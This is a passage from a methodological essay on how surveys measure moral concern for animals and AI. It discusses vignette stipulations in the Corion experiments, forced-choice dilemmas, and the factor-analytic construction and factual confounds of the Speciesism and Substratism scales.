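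*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* measured this problem in experiments with an invented assistant called Corion. In the first, 254 people read either that Corion was autonomous, for example that it could turn itself on and change its own goals, or that it was not. The descriptions didn't mention whether Corion could feel, but people who read that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 256 people read that Corion was or wasn't sentient, and those who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher. From the first experiment alone, the researchers could not have told whether autonomy itself increased moral concern or whether concern rose because people inferred that Corion could feel.

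Two further experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, specified both autonomy and sentience in every version of the vignette, and the unwanted influence of each on the other became much smaller. In the first experiment, the statement about autonomy accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in perceived sentience. This fell to about 2% once the vignette also specified whether Corion was sentient. The share of variation in perceived autonomy explained by the statement about sentience fell from about 40% to 4% or 5%.

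Stating the second feature therefore helped a great deal, but only with beliefs about that feature. Dafoe and colleagues likewise found that specifying background details makes beliefs about those details and closely related matters more equal between groups, but that other beliefs can still differ. A reader who learns that Corion feels pleasure may also assume that it has a human-like body or a memory of its past.

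Another remedy is to build chance into the story, so that respondents have no reason to think the beings differ in any other way. For example, a vignette could describe two identical robots from the same production line, one of which lost its capacity for pain through a random fault. Dafoe and colleagues report that this approach can make all background beliefs more equal, but that it also brings complications. Respondents might, for instance, feel sorry for the faulty robot.

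The Corion experiments also show that people accept some stipulations about AI more readily than others. Participants who read that Corion wasn't sentient rated its sentience at 6 out of 100 on average, while those who read that it had a wide range of sensations and emotions rated it at only 69. Because the second group only partly believed what they read, comparing the two groups probably understates how much sentience would matter to people who fully accepted that Corion was sentient.

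Moral concern rose much less than perceived sentience did, perhaps because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general rather than Corion. If a vignette stipulates facts about one being, the moral question should be about that being.

### Comparing answers with and without the fact

When a survey stipulates equal suffering, researchers can measure the difference in concern that remains, but not how much of the original difference came from beliefs about suffering. To measure that, they also need respondents who make the same comparison without the stipulation. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes designs that give a fact to some respondents and withhold it from others.

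Suppose a researcher randomly divides participants into four groups. Each group rates how bad it would be to harm either a biological human or an exact digital copy of one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the groups also read that the human and the copy suffer equally. The numbers in this example are invented.

| What participants read about suffering | Human | Digital copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
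| Nothing | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| The two suffer equally | 95 | 75 | 20 |

The 20-point difference in the second row is the controlled direct effect, the effect of being digital when beliefs about suffering are fixed. Subtracting it from the original difference gives the intervention effect:

50 − 20 = 30.

Fixing the belief about suffering therefore removes 30 of the 50 points. Acharya and colleagues note that their approach needs weaker assumptions than existing methods. The researchers in the digital-humans study measured beliefs about suffering and had to assume that nothing else explained the link between those beliefs and concern, whereas here researchers randomly assign who reads the fact.

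The controlled direct effect depends on which fact the researcher stipulates. If participants read that neither being can suffer, a participant whose concern equals *p* × *w* would rate harm to both at 0, and the difference would disappear even if she gave digital beings a very low *w*. To measure substratism, the researcher has to stipulate that both beings can suffer.

The 20-point estimate is also too high if some participants reject the stipulation. Suppose that three-quarters of those who read about the digital copy accept it and give an average of 85, while the rest reject it and give an average of 45. The overall average is 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 45 = 75, as in the table. If those who reject the stipulation would also have given 85 had they accepted it, the true controlled direct effect is only 10 points, and the other 10 points of apparent substratism are due to disbelief.

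*Humans first* gave every participant information about mental capacities. Without a comparison group that received no such information, it can't show how much of people's everyday preference for humans depends on their beliefs about animals' minds.

### Do forced choices measure moral worth?

Schenk and colleagues object to dilemmas in which respondents must save either a human or an animal. A respondent who values the two equally has no way to show it, because either choice favours one species. The choice may also reflect usefulness rather than worth, since someone might save a pig because people can eat it.

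A study in *Humans first* supports the first objection. Participants read about a chimpanzee that had to give food either to trapped chimpanzees or to trapped humans with similar abilities. Given only those two options, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. But when the same people answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that both actions were equally right, their average was 3.85, which isn't significantly different from neutral.

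A neutral option solves much of this problem, and people use it. When Caviola and colleagues asked whether a human should save an Atlan or a Bredlan, 95.2% said she should flip a coin. Participants therefore probably did not favour humans over chimpanzees merely because they felt obliged to choose.

Dilemmas also have an advantage over ratings because they make respondents choose between beings, whereas ratings let them score every being highly. In the digital-humans study, people rated harming a chimpanzee as nearly as bad as harming a human, at 83.9 out of 100. Yet in *Humans first*, over three-quarters of respondents saved the human when the chimpanzee had an equal mind. These findings are compatible, because someone who values a chimpanzee at 84% of a human should save the human every time, as should someone who values it at 99% or 1%. A single choice therefore shows which being a respondent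 values more, but not how much more.

Researchers can measure the size of the preference by varying the numbers. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 622 children and adults whether to save humans or various numbers of dogs or pigs. Children aged five to nine often chose to save several dogs over one human, whereas most adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs. If a respondent who thinks that lives add up is undecided between one human and *n* dogs, she values each dog at 1/*n* of a human. An adult who would save one human over any number of dogs may reject adding up lives, so her answer can't be converted into a weight.

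Those answers could also reflect beliefs about how intelligent dogs and pigs are. In a later project, *Becoming speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues therefore gave children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas that varied both species and cognitive capacity.

Usefulness is easier to deal with. Researchers can specify in the vignette that nobody will eat the pig or profit from it, and that the person has no special skills that others depend on. Schenk and colleagues also recommend asking respondents to justify their choices, and using dilemmas alongside measures that let people express concern for several beings. This advice also applies to AI, since researchers have used dilemmas to validate the Substratism Scale.

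### Checking whether the stipulation worked

A comprehension check tests whether respondents understood both the vignette and the question. In the study of the chimpanzee rescuer, only 78% of participants recognised that the question was about what the rescuer ought to do, while 14% thought they were judging whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral. The answers of that 14% would have been meaningless as a measure of concern, even if they had read the facts carefully.

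Researchers need to ask separately whether respondents accept the stated facts, because a respondent can understand that a digital human is supposed to suffer and still not believe that it does.

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | According to the description, how capable of suffering is the digital human? |
| Acceptance | While you were deciding how bad it would be to harm the digital human, how capable of suffering did you assume it was? |
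| Other assumptions | Did you assume that the digital human had a family, or that someone had kept a backup? |

Asking the acceptance question before the moral question reminds respondents of the stipulation, but may also suggest what the researcher expects. If the acceptance question comes afterwards, respondents may use it to justify the judgement they have just made. Researchers can test for order effects in the usual way, by splitting the sample between the two orders.

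In the first study of *Humans first*, participants rated the mental capacities of the individuals in the dilemmas before choosing between them. To find out what people would choose if they saw the minds as equal, Caviola and colleagues excluded 41 participants who had rated the chimpanzees at least five points below humans with the same stated capacities. The pattern of results was the same when they repeated the analysis without exclusions.

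Nobody knows what those 41 people would have chosen if they had accepted the stipulation, but a majority would have favoured the human in both dilemmas even if none of them had. In the dilemma between a human and a chimpanzee with equally high capacities, 195 of the 250 remaining participants favoured the human. Including the 41, the share would be between 67% (195/291) and 81% (236/291). When only the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, the share would be between 57% and 71%.

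As with conditional items, exclusions may remove the people who care least, and this is a bigger problem when different groups judge different beings. Suppose that 100 people rate harm to a human and another 100 rate harm to a digital copy. Everyone would rate harm to the human at 90. If everyone accepted that the copy suffers equally, 60% would rate harm to it at 90 and 40% at 50, giving an average of 74 and a true difference of 16 points. But if the 40% who would give the lower rating refuse to believe that the copy can suffer, and the researcher excludes them, the average for the copy rises to 90. The difference falls to 0, and the researcher wrongly reports that nobody is biased against digital beings.

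Unequal exclusions between groups are a warning sign, so researchers should report them for each version of a vignette. For the last Corion experiment, the paper lists 114 people who failed the attention check after reading that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, compared with 9, 22 and 21 in the other groups. The 114 is probably a misprint, because the sample sizes add up only if the number is 14. If 114 were correct, the imbalance would be serious.

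A better way to compare groups is to ask everyone, before they read a vignette, whether they think a machine could ever suffer. The vignette can't have influenced those answers, so the researcher can compare sceptics who judged the human with sceptics who judged the copy, and do the same for everyone else. If acceptance is low only among the sceptics, the researcher should treat their result as a mixture of disbelief and moral judgement.

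The researcher should report the results with and without exclusions, and also the range of results the excluded people could have produced. In the invented example, the 40 excluded people could have given any rating from 0 to 100, so the true difference could lie anywhere between 36 points in the human's favour and 4 points in the copy's. With a range that wide, the researcher can't tell whether people are biased. The researcher would do better to test the description on a small group first, and rewrite it until most people accept it.

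## Selecting items from a pool to a finished scale

Survey designers usually write more questions than they can use and have to decide which ones to combine into a single score. Psychologists typically give a large pool of candidate items to a large sample and keep the items whose answers correlate with one another. Caviola and colleagues developed the Speciesism Scale this way, and they also tried to keep factual beliefs out of the scale.

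### The candidate items

Caviola and colleagues wrote some items themselves and adapted others from the Animal Attitude Scale and from Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat's scale. They sent the items to experts, including the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise. After they incorporated the experts' comments and dropped items that failed their own criteria, 27 items remained in the pool. They wanted the pool to cover every major form of speciesism and nothing else. The core forms they listed included using animals for entertainment, food and medical experiments.

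In the first study, 1,108 US adults recruited online through Mechanical Turk rated the 27 items in random order. This gave about 41 respondents per item, well above the usual rule of thumb of five or ten. In a small sample, some items will correlate by chance, and the researcher may mistake this for evidence that they measure the same attitude.

### Speciesism and ethical vegetarianism

Factor analysis uses the correlations between all pairs of items to find a few underlying factors that could account for them. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, with each item contributing one unit to the total. The largest factor had an eigenvalue of 9.20, so it accounted for 34% of the variation in the 27 items. The next four had eigenvalues of 2.54, 1.43, 1.37 and 1.04. Researchers often plot these values and keep the factors before the curve flattens out, which here meant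 the first two.

An item's loading shows how closely it is tied to a factor. Like a correlation, it is near 1 or −1 when the tie is close and near 0 when there is almost none. Most items about exploitation, rights and the relative worth of animals loaded on the larger factor, which Caviola and colleagues called speciesism. Five items about eating animals or animal products loaded on the other, which they called ethical vegetarianism. "It is morally wrong to eat fish" had the strongest loading on that factor, at .820. The two factors correlated at −.35, so people who accepted speciesist statements tended to reject vegetarian ones, but there were many exceptions.

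Caviola and colleagues attribute the split to the meat paradox, in which people may reject speciesism until doing so would affect what they eat. The wording of the items may also have contributed. The three strongest vegetarian items all state that something is wrong or required, whereas ten of the 22 items on the speciesism factor state that something is acceptable. Most people probably also rejected all three vegetarian items, and items with lopsided answers can form their own factor for that reason alone.

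Caviola and colleagues kept only the speciesism factor, so the finished scale has no item about food, although food was one of the forms of speciesism they had meant to cover. Someone who eats meat every day but objects to using animals in circuses and laboratories can therefore get a low speciesism score. But the omission is useful in a study of diet, because it keeps views on eating meat out of the score.

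### From ten items to six

Caviola and colleagues then chose ten items with high loadings, giving priority to those that made no factual assumptions about animals' intelligence or suffering. They tested the ten with confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a structure in advance and measures how well it fits the data. Their structure was a single factor, which implies that two items correlate only because both reflect speciesism. The predicted correlation is then the product of their loadings. For the items on circuses and on hunting for sport, the published loadings give roughly

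.701 × .665 ≈ .47.

If the observed correlation were .60, the extra .13 would count against the model.

The comparative fit index, or CFI, summarises such discrepancies. It compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² of the model − its degrees of freedom) / (χ² of the baseline − its degrees of freedom).

Chi-square (χ²) measures a model's total misfit, and the degrees of freedom equal the misfit expected by chance if the model is correct. The difference between them is the excess misfit. A CFI of .98 means that the model has 98% less excess misfit than the baseline. Caviola and colleagues required a CFI of at least .93, but the ten items reached only .88.

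The cause was four pairs of items that had more in common than speciesism. Caviola and colleagues dropped one item from each pair.

| What the pair shared | Kept (loading) | Dropped (loading) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | Circuses (.701) | Hunting for sport (.665) |
| Abstract wording | Animals "always count for less than humans" (.638) | Some beings matter more "just because they belong to a certain species" (.602) |
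| Research | Medical experiments (.597) | Cosmetics research (.631) |
| Rights | Legal rights for chimpanzees (−.527) | Basic rights for animals (−.582) |

The remaining six items had a CFI of .98. The average gap between predicted and observed correlations, another index of fit, rose from .06 to .07, which is slightly worse but still acceptable.

Caviola and colleagues explain why one item in each pair was redundant, but not why they kept the one they did. In three of the four pairs, the dropped item was arguably less confounded. Answers about hunting for sport, which was dropped, depend less on factual beliefs than answers about circuses. Cosmetics research, also dropped, divides consequentialists and deontologists less than medical research does. The third dropped item contained the phrase "just because they belong to a certain species", which is almost the definition of speciesism. Caviola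 and colleagues could have kept both items in each pair by averaging them or by modeling the extra correlation between them.

They also left out an item stating that reducing animals' pain is as morally important as reducing humans' pain. Its loading of −.577 was stronger than those of two items in the final scale, on trading animals and on chimpanzees' rights. Including it would have partly addressed Piazza's later criticism that the scale hardly measures equality.

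### New samples and a retest

The CFI of .98 came from the same 1,108 people whose answers had guided the choice of items. Researchers who remove items until a model fits may be adapting it to the quirks of one sample, so they need to test it on new people. Caviola and colleagues tested theirs on a further 187 people and found an excellent fit (CFI = .99).

In this sample, the model also passed the chi-square test, after failing it in the original one. Caviola and colleagues put little weight on the failure because the test detects even trivial misfit in large samples. The pass also means little, because the test can miss misfit in a sample of only 187 people. The original chi-square was 52.87 with 9 degrees of freedom. The same degree of misfit in the smaller sample would give an average chi-square of about 16, and the model would fail only above 16.9. A third sample of 677 people is more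 informative, and its CFI was again .98.

The second study tested whether these 677 people's scores were stable. Caviola and colleagues invited all of them back after four weeks, without having told them to expect a follow-up, and 333 returned. The two sets of scores correlated at .88, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept exactly the same position relative to everyone else. Cronbach's alpha was .89 the first time and .90 the second, compared with .81 in the original sample.

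Clear factors and stable scores don't show that a scale measures what its name suggests. The satirical *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)* applied standard methods to an absurd construct, addiction to spending time with friends. Answers from 807 people formed three factors, and scores after four weeks correlated with the originals at .72 to .86. Under the criteria used for social media addiction, 69% of participants counted as addicted to spending time with friends.

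### Why the statistics miss the confound

Two of the 27 candidate items were purely factual. One stated that "A pig has a lower capacity to suffer than a human baby", and the other made the same comparison between a pig and a dog. The baby item loaded on the speciesism factor at .598, more strongly than three of the six items in the final scale, and the dog item loaded at .585.

Caviola and colleagues excluded both items by judgement. If they had taken the ten items with the highest loadings on the speciesism factor, they would have kept both, along with another item stating that killing animals is acceptable "because they are less intelligent than humans". That item combines a moral claim with a factual one, and it had the third-highest loading on the factor.

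Factor analysis can help identify a confound that affects only one item. Of the 27 items, the one with the lowest loading (.365) was about whether people should always kill a pig rather than a human embryo. Its loading was probably low because views on abortion influenced the answers but had little to do with the other items. A belief that affects two items, such as one about conditions in laboratories, can produce an unexpectedly high correlation between them. But when a belief affects every item in the same direction, it becomes part of the factor.

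The earlier calculation for concrete items can show this. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a moral belief with a variance of 1, a general belief about how much animals suffer with a variance of 0.25, and an unrelated part with a variance of 1 that differs between items. Any two items then have

correlation = 1.25 / 2.25 ≈ .56.

Because every pair of items correlates equally, a single factor fits perfectly and the CFI is 1. Six such items have an alpha of .88. Yet a fifth of the variance the items share (0.25/1.25) comes from a factual belief about animal suffering. If that belief is as stable as people's moral views, a retest won't reveal this either.

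An item that asked only about animal suffering would also load on this factor. With a small random error (a variance of 0.05), its loading would be about .41. If the moral and factual beliefs correlated at .3, the loading would rise to about .59, close to those of the two pig items. A modest correlation between moral and factual beliefs is therefore enough to make a factual item look like a good measure of prejudice.

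Extracting more factors might have separated the pig items from the others, since two items about the same fact should correlate especially strongly. The published loadings cover only two factors, so one of the smaller factors may have consisted largely of beliefs about pigs. Researchers can test whether factual items form their own factor by deliberately including several in the pool. If they do, any moral item that also loads on that factor may partly measure factual beliefs.

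### Are the six items free of confounds?

Caviola and colleagues conclude that the finished scale contains no items with factual or moral confounds. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion of concrete items, where they call factual confounds inevitable and give circuses as the example. The circus item had the second-highest loading on the speciesism factor and is in the final scale.

The table uses two invented respondents, Clara and Dora, to test the claim. Both give equal interests equal weight, but Clara is optimistic about how people treat animals and Dora is pessimistic. Higher scores indicate more speciesism, and the answer about chimpanzees is already reverse-scored.

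| Item | What Clara believes | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals always count for less than humans | The same as Dora | 1 | 1 |
| Humans may use animals however they want to | The same as Dora | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping animals in circuses is acceptable | Trainers are kind and the animals enjoy performing | 5 | 1 |
| Trading animals like possessions is acceptable | Buyers take good care of them | 4 | 1 |
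| Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights | Existing welfare laws already protect them well | 3 | 1 |
| Medical experiments we wouldn't do on humans are acceptable | The animals feel little pain and the results save many lives | 5 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **3.17** | **1.00** |

The average score in the original sample was 3.64, with a standard deviation of 1.25. Clara therefore looks almost as speciesist as the average participant and scores 1.7 standard deviations above Dora, although the two disagree only about facts. Few real people are likely to combine Clara's values with such optimistic beliefs, so most errors will be smaller. But the example shows that four of the six items allow such errors.

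The two items on which Clara and Dora agree may also partly measure factual beliefs. Someone who thinks that animals barely feel pain might agree that they always count for less, even while giving an animal's pain the same weight as equal human pain. In Caviola and colleagues' later donation study, people with higher speciesism scores tended to rate animals as less capable of suffering.

The item on medical experiments also has a moral confound, because a consequentialist who would accept the same experiments on humans may agree with it and get a higher speciesism score. The item on chimpanzees combines a right to life with a ban on torture, but some people support only the ban.

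The tendency to agree with statements is another source of error. In the printed version, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *Speciesism Scale*, reverse the scoring of only one item. Someone who strongly agrees with all six gets

(5 × 7 + 1) / 6 = 6.0,

which is close to the maximum of 7.

One could justifiably make the more modest claim that none of the six items is purely factual, unlike the statement about "viable alternatives" to animal research in Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat's scale. This improvement came from reading the items critically.

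### The Substratism Scale

Ali Ladak, Janet Pauketat, Jacy Reese Anthis, Steve Loughnan and Matti Wilks followed a similar procedure for AI in the preprint *Substratism*, which *Computers in Human Behavior* has scheduled for its December 2026 issue. They preregistered five studies, with 2,129 participants in total. They reduced a large pool to eight items that reflect a single factor, and confirmed that structure in two new samples.

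Researchers have also used shorter measures. The six items in Pauketat and Anthis's 2022 survey had an alpha of .89. For the AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute averages two items into a substratism index and scores four items on AI minds separately. Researchers can therefore compare substratism between people who do and don't see minds in AI, although the mind items cover only current systems.

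A scale with a single factor can still mix moral beliefs with factual ones, for AI as well as for animals. People may agree with every item that ranks AI below humans because they think machines can't feel anything, and their answers will still be consistent and stable. The problem is probably worse for AI because people disagree so much about whether it can be sentient.

Mentioning the material in an item doesn't solve the problem, because people treat the material as evidence about the mind. The bias that *Anti Robot Speciesism* attributes to such inferences also appeared in two further experiments, one with robots that did purely mechanical work and one in which the researchers reminded participants of robots' advantages, such as superior memory. Compare two possible items:

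- "An AI deserves less moral concern than a human because it is made of silicon."
- "If an AI and a human suffered equally, the AI's suffering would matter less because it is made of silicon."

Someone who believes that silicon can't support feelings could agree with the first sentence on factual grounds alone. If she accepts the supposition in the second, she can agree with it only by giving less weight to equal suffering. A designer who wants to use the eight-item scale to measure substratism in the strict sense should check whether each item tells respondents to assume equal capacities.

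As evidence that the scale is valid, Ladak and his co-authors report that scores predicted whether participants put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations, and whether they chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. But the scale could predict these choices without measuring any bias against silicon. Suppose that everyone would give a sentient AI full moral weight and that people disagreed only about whether AI can be sentient. The sceptics would score higher on any items that don't stipulate sentience, and they would also save the human in the dilemmas and give less to AI.

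Substratism scores were related to some beliefs and behaviour concerning AI, such as seeing it as a threat and how much people interact with it, but had little or no correlation with other prejudices. Speciesism scores, by contrast, correlated at .32 with racism and .41 with sexism in Caviola and colleagues' third study. Ladak and colleagues infer that substratism has partly different psychological causes. Alternatively, the scores may partly reflect doubts about machine consciousness, since people with racist attitudes have no obvious reason to doubt it more than others do.

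A scale with a new name may measure something that existing scales already measure. Across three studies, Davidson, Shaw and Ellis (*Fuzzy constructs in technology usage scales*, 2022) found that many scales of technology use reflect a single, poorly defined construct, although researchers had presented them as distinct. The weak correlations with racism and sexism are evidence that substratism differs from those prejudices, but not that it differs from the belief that AI has no feelings.

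### Judging the items before collecting data

Statistics can't distinguish a shared moral belief from a shared factual one, so people have to judge the content of the items. The HRI Scale Database's *Machines As Social Entities (MASE)* (2025) applies a checklist to a scale of beliefs about machines as social actors. Among other things, reviewers check whether the scale's developers defined the construct and explained how they generated the items, and whether the final items capture the construct. The scale passes all three checks and is rated 85% overall. It loses marks for having fewer than ten participants per item in the initial set, which is much easier to fix than a badly chosen item.

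Designers can judge content more systematically by asking experts to rate how well each item fits a written definition, for example from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The content validity index is the share of experts who choose 3 or 4. But experts may well rate the circus item as highly relevant to speciesism and overlook the factual beliefs behind the answers. Designers should therefore also ask the experts whether two people with the same moral beliefs could answer each item differently because they disagree about the facts.

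The choice of experts also matters. Singer, Horta and Wise have all argued for giving animals more protection, so they may find it hard to imagine how someone like Clara would read the items. Adding a vet, a laboratory scientist and a philosopher who defends giving humans priority over animals would help. For a scale about AI, the panel should include people who disagree about whether machines could be conscious.

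In a sorting task, ordinary people receive the items on cards and put each one into a category, such as "what matters morally", "how things are" or "what the law should be". One way to score an item is

(number who choose the intended category − number who choose the most popular other category) / number of sorters.

Suppose that 20 people sort items meant to measure moral beliefs. If 19 put the statement about the pig and the baby under "how things are" and one puts it under "what matters morally", its score is (1 − 19)/20 = −.9, and the designer removes it. The circus item begins with "It is morally acceptable", so perhaps 18 put it under "what matters morally" and two under "what the law should be", for a score of .8. Sorting is an inexpensive way to find factual statements, but it won't reveal factual beliefs that affect people's answers but aren't stated in the item.

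Cognitive interviews can reveal the factual beliefs behind a respondent's answers. The respondent thinks aloud while she answers, and the interviewer asks what she had in mind. If she says that circuses are fine because "they look after the horses these days", her answer depends on a factual belief. The interviewer can then ask whether she would change her answer if she learned that the trainers beat the horses. For an item about AI, the interviewer might ask which system she was picturing and whether she assumed that it could feel anything.

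A few interviews are often enough to find a common problem. If a share *q* of respondents would mention it, the probability of hearing it at least once in *n* interviews is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* = .2 and ten interviews, the chance of hearing the assumption at least once is 1 − .8¹⁰ ≈ .89. The chance is lower if people keep their assumptions to themselves, so the interviewer should ask directly about the facts after the respondent has finished thinking aloud. People also can't always tell what influenced their answers, and some invent a reason when asked for one. Beliefs about trainers may therefore have affected the answers even if nobody mentions them. If four people out of ten do mention them, that is good reason to rewrite the item before giving it to a thousand.

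## Testing whether factual beliefs still drive the scores

Factual beliefs will probably still influence some of the answers, however carefully a designer words and selects her items. Once she has data, she can look for that influence by comparing the scale with other measures, controlling for factual beliefs statistically, testing single items for bias, and, if she repeats the survey, separating changes in factual beliefs from changes in values. All of these methods work much better if she has also asked respondents directly about their factual beliefs.

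### Comparing the scale with other measures

A scale has discriminant validity if it measures something different from what scales of other concepts measure. Piazza doubts that the Speciesism Scale has it. He cites Suárez-Yera and colleagues (2021), who found very high correlations between Spanish versions of the Speciesism Scale and the Animal Attitude Scale. Since the Animal Attitude Scale measures support for using animals, Piazza concludes that the Speciesism Scale may measure much the same thing.

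Researchers can count the same correlation for or against a scale, depending on what they expected. Suárez Yera (2020), in *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español*, tested both scales on 215 people and reported high correlations "in the expected direction". She expected them because she regarded both scales as measures of general attitudes to animals. Bradley, Mennie and colleagues (2020), in *Some animals are more equal than others*, gave 483 people the Animal Attitude Scale and the new Animal Purpose Questionnaire, and took the high correlation as a sign that the new questionnaire was valid. The overlap is a problem only for researchers who, like Piazza, want to use speciesism to explain support for exploitation.

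To judge whether a correlation is too high, a researcher has to allow for random error, which weakens it:

correlation without error = observed correlation / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other).

The Spanish versions have reliabilities of .82 and .85, so even if they measured exactly the same attitude, their scores would correlate at only about .83. An observed correlation of .75, ignoring its sign, would imply a true correlation of about .90, which would suggest that the two versions measure largely the same attitude.

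*What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals* (2025) reports an attempt to measure speciesism separately from attitudes to animals. A team in Tenerife gave 624 people the Speciesism Scale and the ten-item Animal Attitude Scale. The team dropped five items from the Animal Attitude Scale that they judged to measure speciesism, and the Speciesism Scale's item on chimpanzees' rights, which they judged to measure a positive attitude to animals. The two latent attitudes still had a covariance of −.402, which is a correlation if the team had standardised them. This overlap interfered with the team's predictions, and they removed speciesism from their model.

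The true overlap may be larger than −.402 suggests. The five items they dropped from the Animal Attitude Scale are the five that Higgs and colleagues list as reverse-scored. Every remaining item on that scale therefore favours protecting animals, and every remaining item on the Speciesism Scale favours using them. People who tend to agree with any statement would get high scores on both, which hides part of the negative correlation. Suppose the attitudes truly correlate at −.8, each has a variance of 1, and the tendency to agree adds a shared component with a variance of 0.25:

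correlation = (−.8 + .25) / (1 + .25) = −.44.

A researcher could then mistake one attitude for two moderately related ones, only because agreement means opposite things on the two scales.

Other Spanish data suggest that the two scales can give different results. Vera, Ruiz and Martín (2023), in *Reactions against Farm Animal Abuse*, gave both to 457 people. Women's attitudes to animals were more positive than men's by about 0.8 standard deviations, but women were less speciesist by only about 0.3. The wording may explain the smaller gap, since the team translated the items themselves and dropped the one about chimpanzees because it reduced the scale's consistency. On the complete scale, Caviola and colleagues found a gap of 0.7 between American men and women. Vera and colleagues also found that rural respondents were slightly more speciesist than urban ones (3.73 and 3.45 out of 10), while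 the two groups' attitudes to animals didn't differ significantly. This doesn't show that the rural-urban gap depends on the scale, because they would have to test the difference between the two gaps directly.

None of these comparisons includes a separate measure of factual beliefs. The two scales might correlate because both reflect moral attitudes, or because answers to both depend on beliefs about farms and laboratories. A designer worried about factual beliefs needs to know how closely they correlate with the scale. Caviola and colleagues measured some of these beliefs in their fourth study, which they presented partly as a biology quiz. Speciesism scores correlated at only −.29 with ratings of animals' capacity for suffering, so the two measures shared about 8% of their variance. Correlations with ratings of animals' intelligence were similar or weaker.

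The Speciesism Scale therefore measures more than whether people think animals suffer. The true correlation is probably stronger than −.29, however, because the ratings contain random error and most were near the top of their range. The ratings also don't cover other beliefs that could affect answers to particular items, such as whether circus trainers are kind or whether experiments save lives. Someone designing a scale of attitudes to AI should expect a stronger correlation with beliefs about sentience, because those beliefs vary much more. If the correlation were close to the maximum that the reliabilities allow, the scale would measure little besides scepticism about machine minds.

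### Controlling for factual beliefs

Statistical control estimates how closely a scale is related to an outcome among people with the same factual beliefs. If speciesism scores reflected only doubts about animals' minds, people with the same beliefs about those minds should behave alike whatever their scores.

Caviola and colleagues tested this with charitable donations. They asked 140 American adults to divide 100 points between two charities in each of three scenarios. In every scenario, $10 would keep one individual from pain and suffering for a day. The researchers donated real money in proportion to the answers. Participants then completed the Speciesism Scale and other questionnaires, and rated each kind of individual from 0 to 100 for intelligence and capacity for suffering.

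| Charities | Points given | Capacity for suffering | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans / animals | 67.9 / 32.1 | 96.9 / 84.2 | 87.8 / 39.7 |
| Severely mentally disabled humans / chimpanzees | 72.5 / 27.5 | 90.0 / 91.9 | 54.1 / 66.8 |
| Dogs / pigs | 68.6 / 31.4 | 91.3 / 87.1 | 55.1 / 51.4 |

The uneven split between dogs and pigs could arise without speciesism. Both charities charge the same for a day without suffering, so someone who wants only to prevent as much suffering as possible, and who thinks dogs suffer even slightly more, should give all 100 points to the dogs. The chimpanzee scenario is more informative because participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans and about as capable of suffering, so neither belief gave them a reason to favour the humans. They still gave the humans 72.5 points, though concern for the humans' families may have contributed,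 as in the medicine dilemmas.

Caviola and colleagues then tested whether speciesism scores predicted how each person divided the points. Their regression already included demographic details, measures of empathy and support for social hierarchy, and the ratings of intelligence and suffering. Speciesism scores explained a further 17% of the variation in how people divided points between humans and animals, and a further 7% in each of the other scenarios.

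The published coefficients for speciesism are −.46, .30 and −.27, in the order of the table above. Their signs almost certainly reflect how the researchers coded the data, although the paper describes the outcome each time as donations to the "superior" group compared with the "inferior" one. Under that description, the coefficients would mean that more speciesist people gave less to humans and less to dogs. The coefficients for beliefs change direction in the same way, and the belief that pigs suffer more has a positive coefficient in the third scenario. The tests of whether the average differed from 50 points also have negative values in the first and third scenarios. Both patterns make sense if the researchers counted the points given to animals in the first scenario, disabled humans in the second and pigs in the third. On that reading, a speciesism score one standard deviation higher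 went with about 12 fewer points for animals, 7 more for disabled humans and 5 fewer for pigs.

### Why control is incomplete

Controlling for a belief removes its influence only if the researcher has measured it perfectly, as Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) explain in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. A rough measure captures only part of the belief, and the rest still contributes to the correlation between the scale and the outcome. The researcher then sees a correlation remain after the control and attributes it to the scale.

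Suppose that speciesism scores and donations each correlate at .6 with people's true beliefs about animal suffering and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at .6 × .6 = .36. If the researcher's measure of the belief has a reliability of .6, its squared correlation with either one is .36 × .6 = .216, and the correlation that remains after controlling for it is

(.36 − .216) / (1 − .216) ≈ .18.

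The right answer is 0, because in this example speciesism scores are connected with donations only because of the belief. The false correlation shrinks as the measure improves.

| Reliability of the belief measure | False correlation after control |
|---|---|
| .4 | .25 |
| .6 | .18 |
| .8 | .10 |
| .9 | .05 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

A larger sample makes a false positive more likely. A researcher would find the false correlation of .18 statistically significant more than half the time with 140 people, and almost always with 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found in simulations that the rate of false positives can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate.

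Random error in the suffering ratings is unlikely to account for the whole donation result. In the scenario with humans and animals, the coefficient for speciesism was .46, ignoring the sign. Suppose that the ratings have a reliability of .6 and, as an extreme assumption, that people's actual beliefs about animal suffering completely determine their donations. Given the observed correlation of .29 between speciesism and the ratings, random error would then produce a speciesism coefficient of only about .16.

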